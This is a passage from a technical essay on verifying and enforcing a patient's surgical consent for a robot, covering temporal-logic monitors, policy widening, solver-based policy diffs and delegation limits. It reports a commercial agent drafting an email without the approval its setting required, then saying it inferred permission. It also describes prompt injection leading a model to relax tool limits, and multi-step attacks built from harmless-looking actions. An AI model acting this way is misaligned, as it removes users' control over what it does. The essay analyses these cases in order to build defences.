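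For Ana, the description of actions might specify that incising requires consent and an intact arm, and produces an open wound. But a plan in this logic is a fixed sequence of actions, and only those actions change the state. Under the frame rule, any fact that an action does not mention stays the same in the next state. So if Ana's consent is true before R cleans the skin, it is still true when R sutures. The logic would certify the sequence clean, incise, excise, suture, dress, which breaks the consent rule in four of the six traces. This is not a flaw in deterministic planning, for which Hill and colleagues designed the logic. To cover consent that may be withdrawn, the logic would need plans that branch and a patient who can act between the steps.

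Model checking can include such a patient. *Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent* (2024) first verifies that PILOT, a language for privacy policies, meets the EU's requirements for informed consent. It then shows that concrete consent systems refine PILOT, meaning they behave only in ways PILOT allows, so they meet the same requirements. R's designers could likewise prove the full rule for a simple model of the operation, then show that the real controller refines it.

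### Monitors that enforce consent rules

"Statically certifying the behavior of large, complex systems is often impossible," write Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*. Their alternative is a monitor with rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which combines operators such as "since" with time limits and with statements about all users or all items of data. In a slightly simplified form, their consent rule is

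□∀c, d, u: use(c, d, u) → (¬revoke(u, c) S consent(u, c)) ∨ ◆legalGround(u, d)

Here c is a category of data, d an item, u a user, and ◆ means "at some time up to now". The system may use the data only if the user has consented and has not since revoked that consent, or if the system has claimed another legal ground.

The second option is a large exception. In the 2023 system, an application claims a legal ground other than consent by executing an instruction, and Hublet and colleagues say that software cannot check whether the claim is valid. For data, this reflects the law, which recognises such grounds. A similar exception in R's specification would let the planner cut without Ana's agreement.

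A monitor is sound if the system always complies once the monitor has corrected it, and transparent if it leaves compliant behaviour unchanged. A monitor that blocked every cut would be sound but not transparent. A monitor for the consent rule can be both, provided it can suppress data use.

The computing overhead is small and falling. The 2025 paper replayed a real log from a job-application system at increasing speeds. The table shows each tool's results for the consent rule at the highest tested speed it could keep up with.

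| Tool | Average delay | Longest delay | Events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnfPoly | 0.17 ms | 1 ms | 6,480 |
| WhyEnf | 7.6 ms | 30 ms | 101 |
| EnfGuard | 0.39 ms | 2 ms | 1,619 |

EnfPoly is the fastest tool but cannot enforce duties with deadlines. EnfGuard, the newest, can enforce them and also supports counting. A delay of 2 milliseconds would hardly matter compared with the 2 seconds that Ana's message may take.

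A correct formula does not guarantee a working system. In *Making Web Applications GDPR Compliant*, Kalinowski, Klein and colleagues (2025) independently tested three privacy frameworks by running the same small blog application in each. Only the 2023 system of Hublet and colleagues let users withdraw their consent. But it slowed one function by up to 518%, possibly because it contacts a separate enforcement service for each decision. Race conditions also crashed it when several people used it at once.

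#### Why a monitor cannot replace the proof

A monitor that enforced the rule for ρ₁ alone would suppress every crossing after Ana withdraws. This would produce the last column of the six-trace table, where two traces have an open wound. Adding ρ₂ would let R close the wound but would not make R do it.

WhyEnf and EnfGuard can enforce some duties by causing events. When a system must comply with a user's deletion request within 30 days, Hublet and colleagues show that WhyEnf waits until the deadline and then orders the deletion. This works because the model treats deletion as a single event that happens on command. Suturing, however, takes up to 6 minutes and may need thread, light and a patient who keeps still. If a monitor detects that R cannot close the wound, it is already too late to prevent the incision. Only a check made beforehand can rule out incisions that R might be unable to close.

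On the other hand, the proof relies on predictions about the room, while the monitor checks what actually happens. If Ana faints or a sensor fails in a way the world model didn't include, the monitor can still block the next cut. It makes sense to use the proof mainly for the duty to close and the monitor as a second defence for the prohibition on cutting.

### What every proof assumes

The six-trace proof is only as reliable as its world model. It assumes that R can always finish the stitches within 6 minutes. If a suture can break, the wound is still open at the deadline in some traces that the verifier never checked. The proof also assumes that Ana's attempts to withdraw have the effects the model gives them.

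The sensors also have to be right. "Ana has not withdrawn" is defined by the absence of an event, so it would seem true if her button were broken or a microphone missed a quiet "stop". The record ρ₂ ends when the wound is closed, so if a camera wrongly detected a closed wound, R would lose permission before finishing the job.

Then every crossing has to pass through the components that the proof describes, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) requires the system to report every action that the rule mentions and to be able to suppress or cause those that the monitor is meant to control. No logical tool can confirm that a system meets these requirements, so a technical expert has to inspect it or build the connections. For R, this work extends to other agents that received a permission or data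 earlier. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that another agent may carry on as if consent were still in effect.

Finally, the formula has to mean what its writers intended. Hublet and colleagues re-examined DAPRECO, a formal version of much of the EU's data protection law. They chose the clause requiring an organisation to be able to demonstrate a person's consent, because DAPRECO's creators had used it to show how they validated formulas with legal experts. As written, the duty arose only if the person consented at the moment the organisation processed the data. Ana signs at 08:50 and R cuts after 09:00, so the hospital would never have had to show that she agreed. Adding the operator "once" makes earlier consent count too. Hublet and colleagues did not involve legal experts in their own study.

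## How a specification comes to permit more than was agreed, and how to detect it

DAPRECO's formula was wrong from the start. A specification can also match what Ana agreed to when she signs but stop matching it later, because someone edits her record or changes a definition the specification uses. The verifier gives no warning of this, since it only tests plans against the current specification.

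### Why no check fails

Write Acc(S) for the set of plans that pass under a specification S:

Acc(S) = {π : every trace in Tr(π) satisfies S}

Suppose the hospital adds "or if clinically necessary" to Ana's record, and a programmer adds this to the full rule as one more alternative:

cross(d, Ana, a, τ, t) → (∃ρ: covers(ρ, d, a, τ, t) ∧ window(ρ, t) ∧ once(ρ, τ, t) ∧ standing(ρ, τ, t)) ∨ necessary(a, τ, t)

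Call the old rule S and the new one S′. An extra alternative cannot turn a permitted crossing into a forbidden one, so every trace that satisfies S also satisfies S′. It follows that

Acc(S) ⊆ Acc(S′)

Every plan that passed before the edit still passes, and its old proof is still valid. If the hospital tests the edit by rerunning the plans it already uses, they will all pass.

The change is visible only in plans that used to fail. A plan that removes a second lump, cuts Ana's right arm, or keeps cutting after she says "stop" now passes if the world model classifies that action as necessary, because the conditions on scope, time, number of uses and withdrawal don't apply to the new clause.

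If the programmer had put the clause inside *covers* instead, a "necessary" cut would still need an open time window, an unused consent and no withdrawal, but it could still be on the wrong arm. The form's wording is the same in both cases, so a clinician who approves it has not settled which of the two rules R will follow.

If an edit makes a rule too strict, people usually notice because a plan fails, an operation stops and somebody complains. They are less likely to notice an edit that makes a rule too loose, since it doesn't cause such a failure. Over many edits, this probably pushes specifications towards permitting more, even if everyone involved is careful.

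One easy defence is to keep a set of plans that the verifier must reject, such as one that cuts the right arm, one that cuts at 11:01 and one that ignores a withdrawal. If the verifier accepts any of them after an edit, the edit has widened the specification, although the set covers only the mistakes that someone thought of.

### Words that cover too much

In the simplest case, a specification permits more than was agreed because it uses a broader term. For example, someone copies Ana's record into a new template and writes "left arm" instead of "left forearm". The phrase looks right because the tumour is in her left arm, but the specification now permits R to cut above the elbow.

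A term can also be too broad because of how the vocabulary represents it. In *AutoCedar*'s running example, a musician lets her band members download an album. If the data model records only that a user is a "band member", a member of any band can download it. No later check can find this mistake, because they all use the same vocabulary. A hospital would make the same mistake by giving each patient a single field called "consented". Ana might have consented only to a blood test, but R would read the field as permission to operate.

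#### A changed definition under unchanged text

Cutler and colleagues show how a permission can grow without any edit to the policy. In their example, a policy for a code-hosting service permits any action *in* a list that includes "write to repository". An older pair of policies names each action exactly. The two versions allow the same requests until someone files a new action under "write to repository". Only the version with *in* permits the new action.

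Classifying "amputate" as a kind of "operate" would widen Ana's permission in the same way, without changing her record, her signature or the fingerprint of the text.

#### Wildcards and defaults

A wildcard is a pattern such as "left-forearm-\*", which matches every name that begins that way. Suppose the hospital's body map divides the forearm into eight zones of skin, and the record uses the wildcard to cover all eight. When someone adds "left-forearm-tendon" to the map, the record covers the tendon too. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) examines this problem in Microsoft's cloud, whose access rules have been studied much less than Amazon's.

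An omission can have the same effect as a wildcard. Cedar denies requests by default, so a missing permit policy is safe, but a missing restriction within a permit policy means "any". If an editor deletes the line that names Ana's left forearm, the remaining policy lets R cut any body site of any patient, provided the other conditions hold.

### Two consents with a joint effect

Suppose Ana signs a second record that lets R give her a mild sedative if she feels anxious. R gives the sedative at 09:20 and makes a cut at 09:30, when she is too drowsy to say "stop". She agreed to both the sedative and the cut, but not to being unable to end the operation.

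When every action in a plan is permitted, checking the actions one at a time won't detect harm they cause in combination. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* when discussing Conseca, a system that uses a language model to write a security policy for each task. Conseca checks individual actions, so a planner under an attacker's influence could propose a series of steps that look harmless separately but do damage together.

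Ana's specification needs a rule about the whole trace. Requiring that she can always communicate "stop" within 2 seconds would rule out this plan, if the world model includes the effects of sedatives. A simpler rule is □(cut → ¬sedated), which forbids cutting while she is sedated. Either way, someone has to notice that the two permissions interact.

### Authority gained along a chain of agents

The vessel-sealing device V might have wider permissions than R because other surgeons also use it. Suppose V is allowed to cut any site that a surgeon requests. R could then request that V cut Ana's right arm, and a gate that checked only V's permissions would allow the cut.

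Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give rules for combining the permissions of a caller i and the agent j that it calls. Each agent has a security profile p (from low to very high), a set of tools T, a set of data and memory it may use Θ, a budget B and a requirement for human approval h, which is either on or off. The call runs under

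p = the stricter of pᵢ and pⱼ

T = Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ

Θ = Θᵢ ∩ Θⱼ

B = min(Bᵢ, Bⱼ)

h = hᵢ ∨ hⱼ

An intersection is never larger than either of its sets, a minimum is never larger than either number, and "or" keeps any approval requirement that either agent had. So a call can never have more authority than either the caller or the agent it calls. Tripathi and colleagues also prove that the result is the least restrictive one that respects both sets of limits. For agents called in parallel, they add that what the caller keeps plus what it hands out must not exceed its remaining budget.

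If R may cut and seal vessels only in Ana's left forearm, while V may do both anywhere, a call from R to V covers only the left forearm. The right arm is safe, but V may now cut the left forearm, which Ana allowed only R to do.

Tripathi and colleagues tested the rules on 1,936 actions, 842 of them unsafe. The comparison system checked only users' roles and lists of permitted tools.

| Measure | Roles and tool lists | Policy algebra |
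|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped, restricted or held for approval | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions stopped, restricted or held for approval | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Delegations to a weaker security profile | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median delay per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The zero is what the theorem predicts. The 44 unsafe actions that still got through had other causes, such as a misclassified document, a missing risk label or out-of-date information about a service. Tripathi and colleagues separate the two sources of error. If c is the true situation and ĉ is the description that reaches the gate, then

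Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(ĉ ≠ c) + Pr(unsafe action allowed | ĉ = c)

The algebra reduces only the second term. If the gate's data labels Ana's right arm as her left, even perfect rules for combining permissions will not help. The researchers also used their own test cases, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

The theorem has two further limits when applied to consent. First, it is about combining existing policies, and Tripathi and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee survives a policy update, so it would not have stopped the clause "or if clinically necessary". Second, consent records do not combine by intersection. Ana's rule requires only that at least one record cover a crossing, so each new record can add to what R may do.

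### A faulty translation

Clinicians will probably describe permissions in ordinary language and have a language model turn them into code. Suppose the instructions for Ana's operation are "R may operate between 09:00 and 11:00. R may operate while the clinician is in the room." The author means that both conditions must hold. A model could easily write one permit policy for each sentence, and Cedar allows a request if either policy matches. R could then operate at 10:00 without the clinician in the room, or at midnight with the clinician there.

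*AutoCedar* tests such translations on 200 requirements, each with a correct policy for comparison. When a model wrote the policy directly, 132 of the 200 policies (66%) allowed exactly the right requests. With the AutoCedar method, the same model got 178 right (89%). The method breaks the requirements into small statements for a reviewer to approve. It uses these to calculate what the policy must and must not allow, and a solver then checks the policy against those limits.

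Of the 22 remaining cases, three did not finish and 19 produced a wrong policy that passed every check. Of those 19 errors, 17 were widenings, in which the limits themselves required the policy to allow something that the correct policy forbids. The requirements in this test were more explicit than most real documents, because a model had written them from structured descriptions.

A model that edits policies during a task adds another risk. Villa and colleagues discuss Progent, which limits the tools an agent can use and can optionally let a language model update those limits as the agent works. Hostile text in a tool's output could lead the model to relax the limits. Progent divides each update into two steps, so an attacker has to deceive the model twice, but the defence still depends on the model recognising malicious instructions.

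### One approval treated as a standing permission

Ana might approve one extra scan at 09:15, and R might record that she approves of scans in general. A system that does this applies a decision about one case to all later ones. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found two research systems that learn rules from a user's choices in this way but don't let the user prevent or undo the change.

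The survey covers 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let different users set different permissions for an AI agent. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Eleven use formal methods to write their policies, but none has a proof that the code enforcing the policy is correct. Ana's case needs both revocation and verified enforcement, so none of the 21 would be enough.

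Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They gave each chatbot access to a test email account and each desktop agent access to a folder, asked them to do simple tasks under every available setting, and then tried to revoke the access. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permissions to set.

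Claude offers three settings for each action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. According to the browser's log, the system had marked the action as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Users could stop this behaviour only by blocking the action or disconnecting the tool.

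Under this setting, the agent was supposed to ask a separate question, but it treated the request as the answer. That inference may have been reasonable, since someone who asks for a draft presumably wants one. But if R worked this way, Ana's "please take the tumour out" could replace the confirmation on her bedside device.

The researchers found no way within the Claude Cowork app to revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the old permissions, but reopening an old session restored them. PORTICO removes this lingering authority by closing each grant.

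The findings have limits. One person did most of the classifying of the research systems, and the survey stops in early summer 2026. The tests of commercial products used a few simple tasks, and the researchers could not inspect the products' internal code. They reproduced the email behaviour at least three times in June and July, and on 2 July reported it to Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their paper cites news from as late as September but mentions no reply or fix. Both products may have changed since the tests.

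### Asking a solver for the difference

Widening has an exact definition, so a computer can search for it. Let *old* and *new* be formulas that are true of the requests each version of a policy allows. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none. The query is

new(q) ∧ ¬old(q)

Any answer to the query is a request that the new version allows and the old one forbids. If no answer exists, the new version allows nothing extra. Running the query in the other direction as well shows whether the old version allows anything that the new one forbids. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same two-way test to define when one policy is strictly more permissive than another.

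| new ∧ ¬old | old ∧ ¬new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | No answer | Both allow the same requests |
| Answer | No answer | The new version is wider |
| No answer | Answer | The new version is narrower |
| Answer | Answer | Each allows something the other forbids |

The last row also counts as a widening, even if the new version looks stricter overall.

#### A query for Ana

Ana's signed permission, in simplified form, is

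old(q) = (site = leftForearm) ∧ (09:00 ≤ time ≤ 10:54) ∧ (operations = 0) ∧ ¬withdrawn

where *operations* is the number of operations R has already begun under her consent. After the hospital's edit, the formula is

new(q) = old(q) ∨ necessary

The query then simplifies to necessary ∧ ¬old(q), and the solver might return

site = rightArm, time = 23:00, operations = 1, withdrawn = true, necessary = true

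Nobody who saw this answer would think that the edit was a minor clarification. Suppose the hospital explains that it only wanted R to be able to reopen the wound if some of the tumour remained. It could rewrite the permission as

new₂(q) = (site = leftForearm) ∧ (09:00 ≤ time ≤ 10:54) ∧ ¬withdrawn ∧ (operations = 0 ∨ necessary)

The solver still finds answers, but they all violate *old* by having *operations* above 0, because the site, the time and the absence of a withdrawal match the old permission. The edit therefore permits further operations on the same forearm, during the same two hours, while her consent stands. A clinician can explain this to Ana in one sentence. The rewrite also sets no limit on how many times R may reopen the wound.

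The first answer a solver returns may not be the most worrying one. The solver might have returned a necessary cut to the left forearm at 10:55, which looks trivial. Reviewers should therefore add conditions to the query, such as whether any newly permitted request has withdrawn = true.

#### Tools and speed

Margrave (2005) was an early tool for this kind of comparison. It analyses the effects of changes to policies in XACML, a standard access-control language. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) notes that this analysis cannot handle many of the ways XACML combines policies, and that methods using SMT solvers scale much better.

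Amazon's Zelkova translates cloud access policies into formulas for SMT solvers and compares how much the policies allow. Amazon runs it internally at scale, but *CloudSec* (2023) points out that outsiders cannot adapt it to other languages because its code is closed. *CloudSec* also describes a comparison on which one solver hung and another found the proof. For R, a solver timeout should count as a widening.

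A request may also depend on several policies at once. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a later tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that can check properties across different types of AWS policy. A hospital would similarly need to compare all its rules before and after an edit, since a harmless-looking change to one file may remove the only limit on a permission in another.

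Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough that a solver can, in principle, decide every such comparison. Cutler and colleagues compared old and new versions of the policies for three sample applications, and a comparison took 75.1 milliseconds on average. At that speed, a hospital could run the check every time someone edits a policy. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced free, open-source tools for such checks in June 2025.

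#### What to compare

The comparison should use the permission that Ana signed as its baseline, not the previous version of the file. If an unauthorised widening gets into version 2, a comparison between versions 2 and 3 will not flag it, because it is already part of the baseline.

A changed definition can also widen a permission whose text stays the same. Suppose the record still permits cuts to the "left forearm", but the body map now includes a ninth zone under that term. If the solver uses the new map for both versions, it will report that they are equivalent, because their text is identical. The check must expand the old text with the old definitions and the new text with the new ones. It will then return zone 9 as the difference. The hospital should also run the check whenever the body map or the list of actions changes, even if nobody has edited a policy.

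*AutoCedar* describes a similar upper limit on a policy, called a ceiling. The solver checks whether the policy allows anything outside the ceiling and, if so, returns a counterexample. But the system builds ceilings only for actions that the written requirements mention. If Ana's form covers cutting but doesn't mention photographs, a stray rule that lets R photograph her arm would pass the check. A ceiling for Ana should cover every action in the vocabulary and forbid whatever her record leaves out.

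More general checks would miss most of these cases. *AutoCedar* reports that Amazon's AgentCore Policy, which also translates ordinary language into Cedar, checks whether the result is valid and whether it contains empty or conflicting rules. A rule that permits cutting the "left arm" passes all of these checks. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises treating the language model as an untrusted actor, and the same caution should apply when a model writes the policy.

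Comparing requests also misses joint effects. If Ana adds the record for the sedative, the solver reports that R may now give her a sedative, which she knows, but not that she may then be unable to stop the next cut.

### Measuring how much a policy permits

A solver's answer shows that a permission has grown, but not by how much. Quacky, an open-source tool for cloud policies, estimates this by model counting, or calculating how many requests satisfy a formula without listing them all. It can also compare the counts for two policies.

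Suppose a request specifies only a body site and a minute. Ana's permission covers her forearm for the 114 minutes from 09:00 to 10:54, so it allows 114 requests. A revised version covers her forearm and her hand, but only for the first 50 minutes, so it allows 100. Measured by the number of requests allowed, the revised version is about 12% less permissive, but it lets R cut her hand, which her original permission did not.

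Counting only the new requests is more useful. The revised version allows 50 that the signed one did not, all of them on the hand. This number still depends on how finely the model divides time and the body. If the model used seconds instead of minutes, the count would be 3,000 for the same permission. A count also treats every request equally, whether the cut is 2 millimetres from the agreed line or through a tendon.

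A count of the requests that an edit newly permits works best as an alarm. If a small edit adds millions of requests, someone has probably used a wildcard or deleted a restriction. A low count is no evidence that an edit is safe, because a single new request may be the one Ana would have refused.

### Tests for rules that no longer forbid anything

An exception can grow until nothing remains of the rule. The test is to ask the solver for a request that the rule still forbids:

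forbidden(q) ∧ ¬exception(q)

If there is no answer, the rule is empty. The opposite fault is an exception that never applies, which leaves Ana without her operation. *AutoCedar* describes a test for both faults that requires each condition to allow some, but not all, requests of the relevant kind. Cedar's validator also warns when it detects that a policy's condition is always true or always false.

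An empty rule, one that covers no requests, is hard to spot because it easily passes other tests. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) checked whether prohibitions that a person and three language models had written from the text of five public policies wrongly blocked permitted requests. Twelve of the models' clauses passed only because they covered no requests. Someone who saw only the passes might count those clauses among the system's safeguards.

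The test should cover each stage of the operation separately. Suppose a drafter writes "after a withdrawal, R must not cut, unless a wound is open", meaning to let R finish closing. This rule still forbids a first incision after Ana withdraws, so it passes a test over the whole operation. But once R has made that incision, the exception applies for as long as the wound is open, and the rule forbids nothing. Adding "wound = open" to the query exposes this.

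The model given to the solver also needs to exclude requests that cannot occur. Suppose the exception reads "unless the patient has agreed to treatment", and every patient signs a general treatment form on arrival. The solver will return a patient who never signed, so the rule will appear to forbid something, although no such patient ever reaches R. Once the model includes the admission procedure, the solver will find no request that the rule forbids.

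### Who may approve a widening

The solver's result can be used to decide when a new permission takes effect. If the new permission allows only requests that Ana's signed permission allows, it takes effect at once. If it allows anything more, it has no effect until she agrees to the difference, because only she can give up her claim. Tripathi and colleagues use a related rule for shared services, where a change to an approved security profile triggers a review before anyone can use the service under the new profile.

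Automatic narrowing can cause harm. The second record, ρ₂, lets R close the wound after Ana withdraws. Narrowing ρ₂ at 09:30 would force R to leave her arm open. So permission to cut should narrow automatically, but once there is a wound, ρ₂ should change only if Ana refuses the stitches or a clinician takes over.

Badly drafted restrictions can also block much legitimate work. In the study by Sarghaleh and Hazrati, some prohibitions came from sentences that explicitly restricted an action to certain people. Depending on who wrote them, 50% to 70% of these prohibitions blocked something the full policy allowed, mainly because a sentence like "only nurses may read this record" applied to its own section, while rules elsewhere gave other people access. Without a check, the four sets of prohibitions would have blocked between 16% and 78% of everything the policies permit. A hospital that lets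 restrictions take effect automatically should at least test that R can still complete the operation.

It is harder to know whether Ana's agreement to a widening means much. Michael and Roesner cite research finding that people who face too many prompts often grant more than they should and start to ignore warnings. They expect the same of people using commercial agents that ask for approval at every step. Most of the research they cite is about online privacy and computer security warnings, so it does not show how large the effect would be for a patient during surgery. Ana might read more carefully because it is her arm, but she might also agree more readily because she is anxious and wants the operation to end.

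It is better to make requests to widen consent rare than to let another AI model answer them for Ana. Having a model answer would reduce the number of prompts, and some commercial agents already do this, but it would give the model a power that belongs to her. Tripathi and colleagues list overwhelmed human approvers among the threats to a system, and suggest grouping requests and asking only when the risk justifies it. For Ana, small variations such as the exact length of the incision belong in the original record, so that nobody has to ask about them later.

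The planner should not be able to trigger a request, because it benefits from every "yes". Any request to Ana should describe the difference the solver found, and her silence should count as a refusal.

Even then, some requests should wait. If R finds a second lump at 09:40, asking about it then would make Ana decide with her arm open and little time to think. Unless the lump is an emergency, R should close the wound and ask her another day. She may need a second incision that a quick "yes" could have avoided, but she will be able to refuse it without an open wound.
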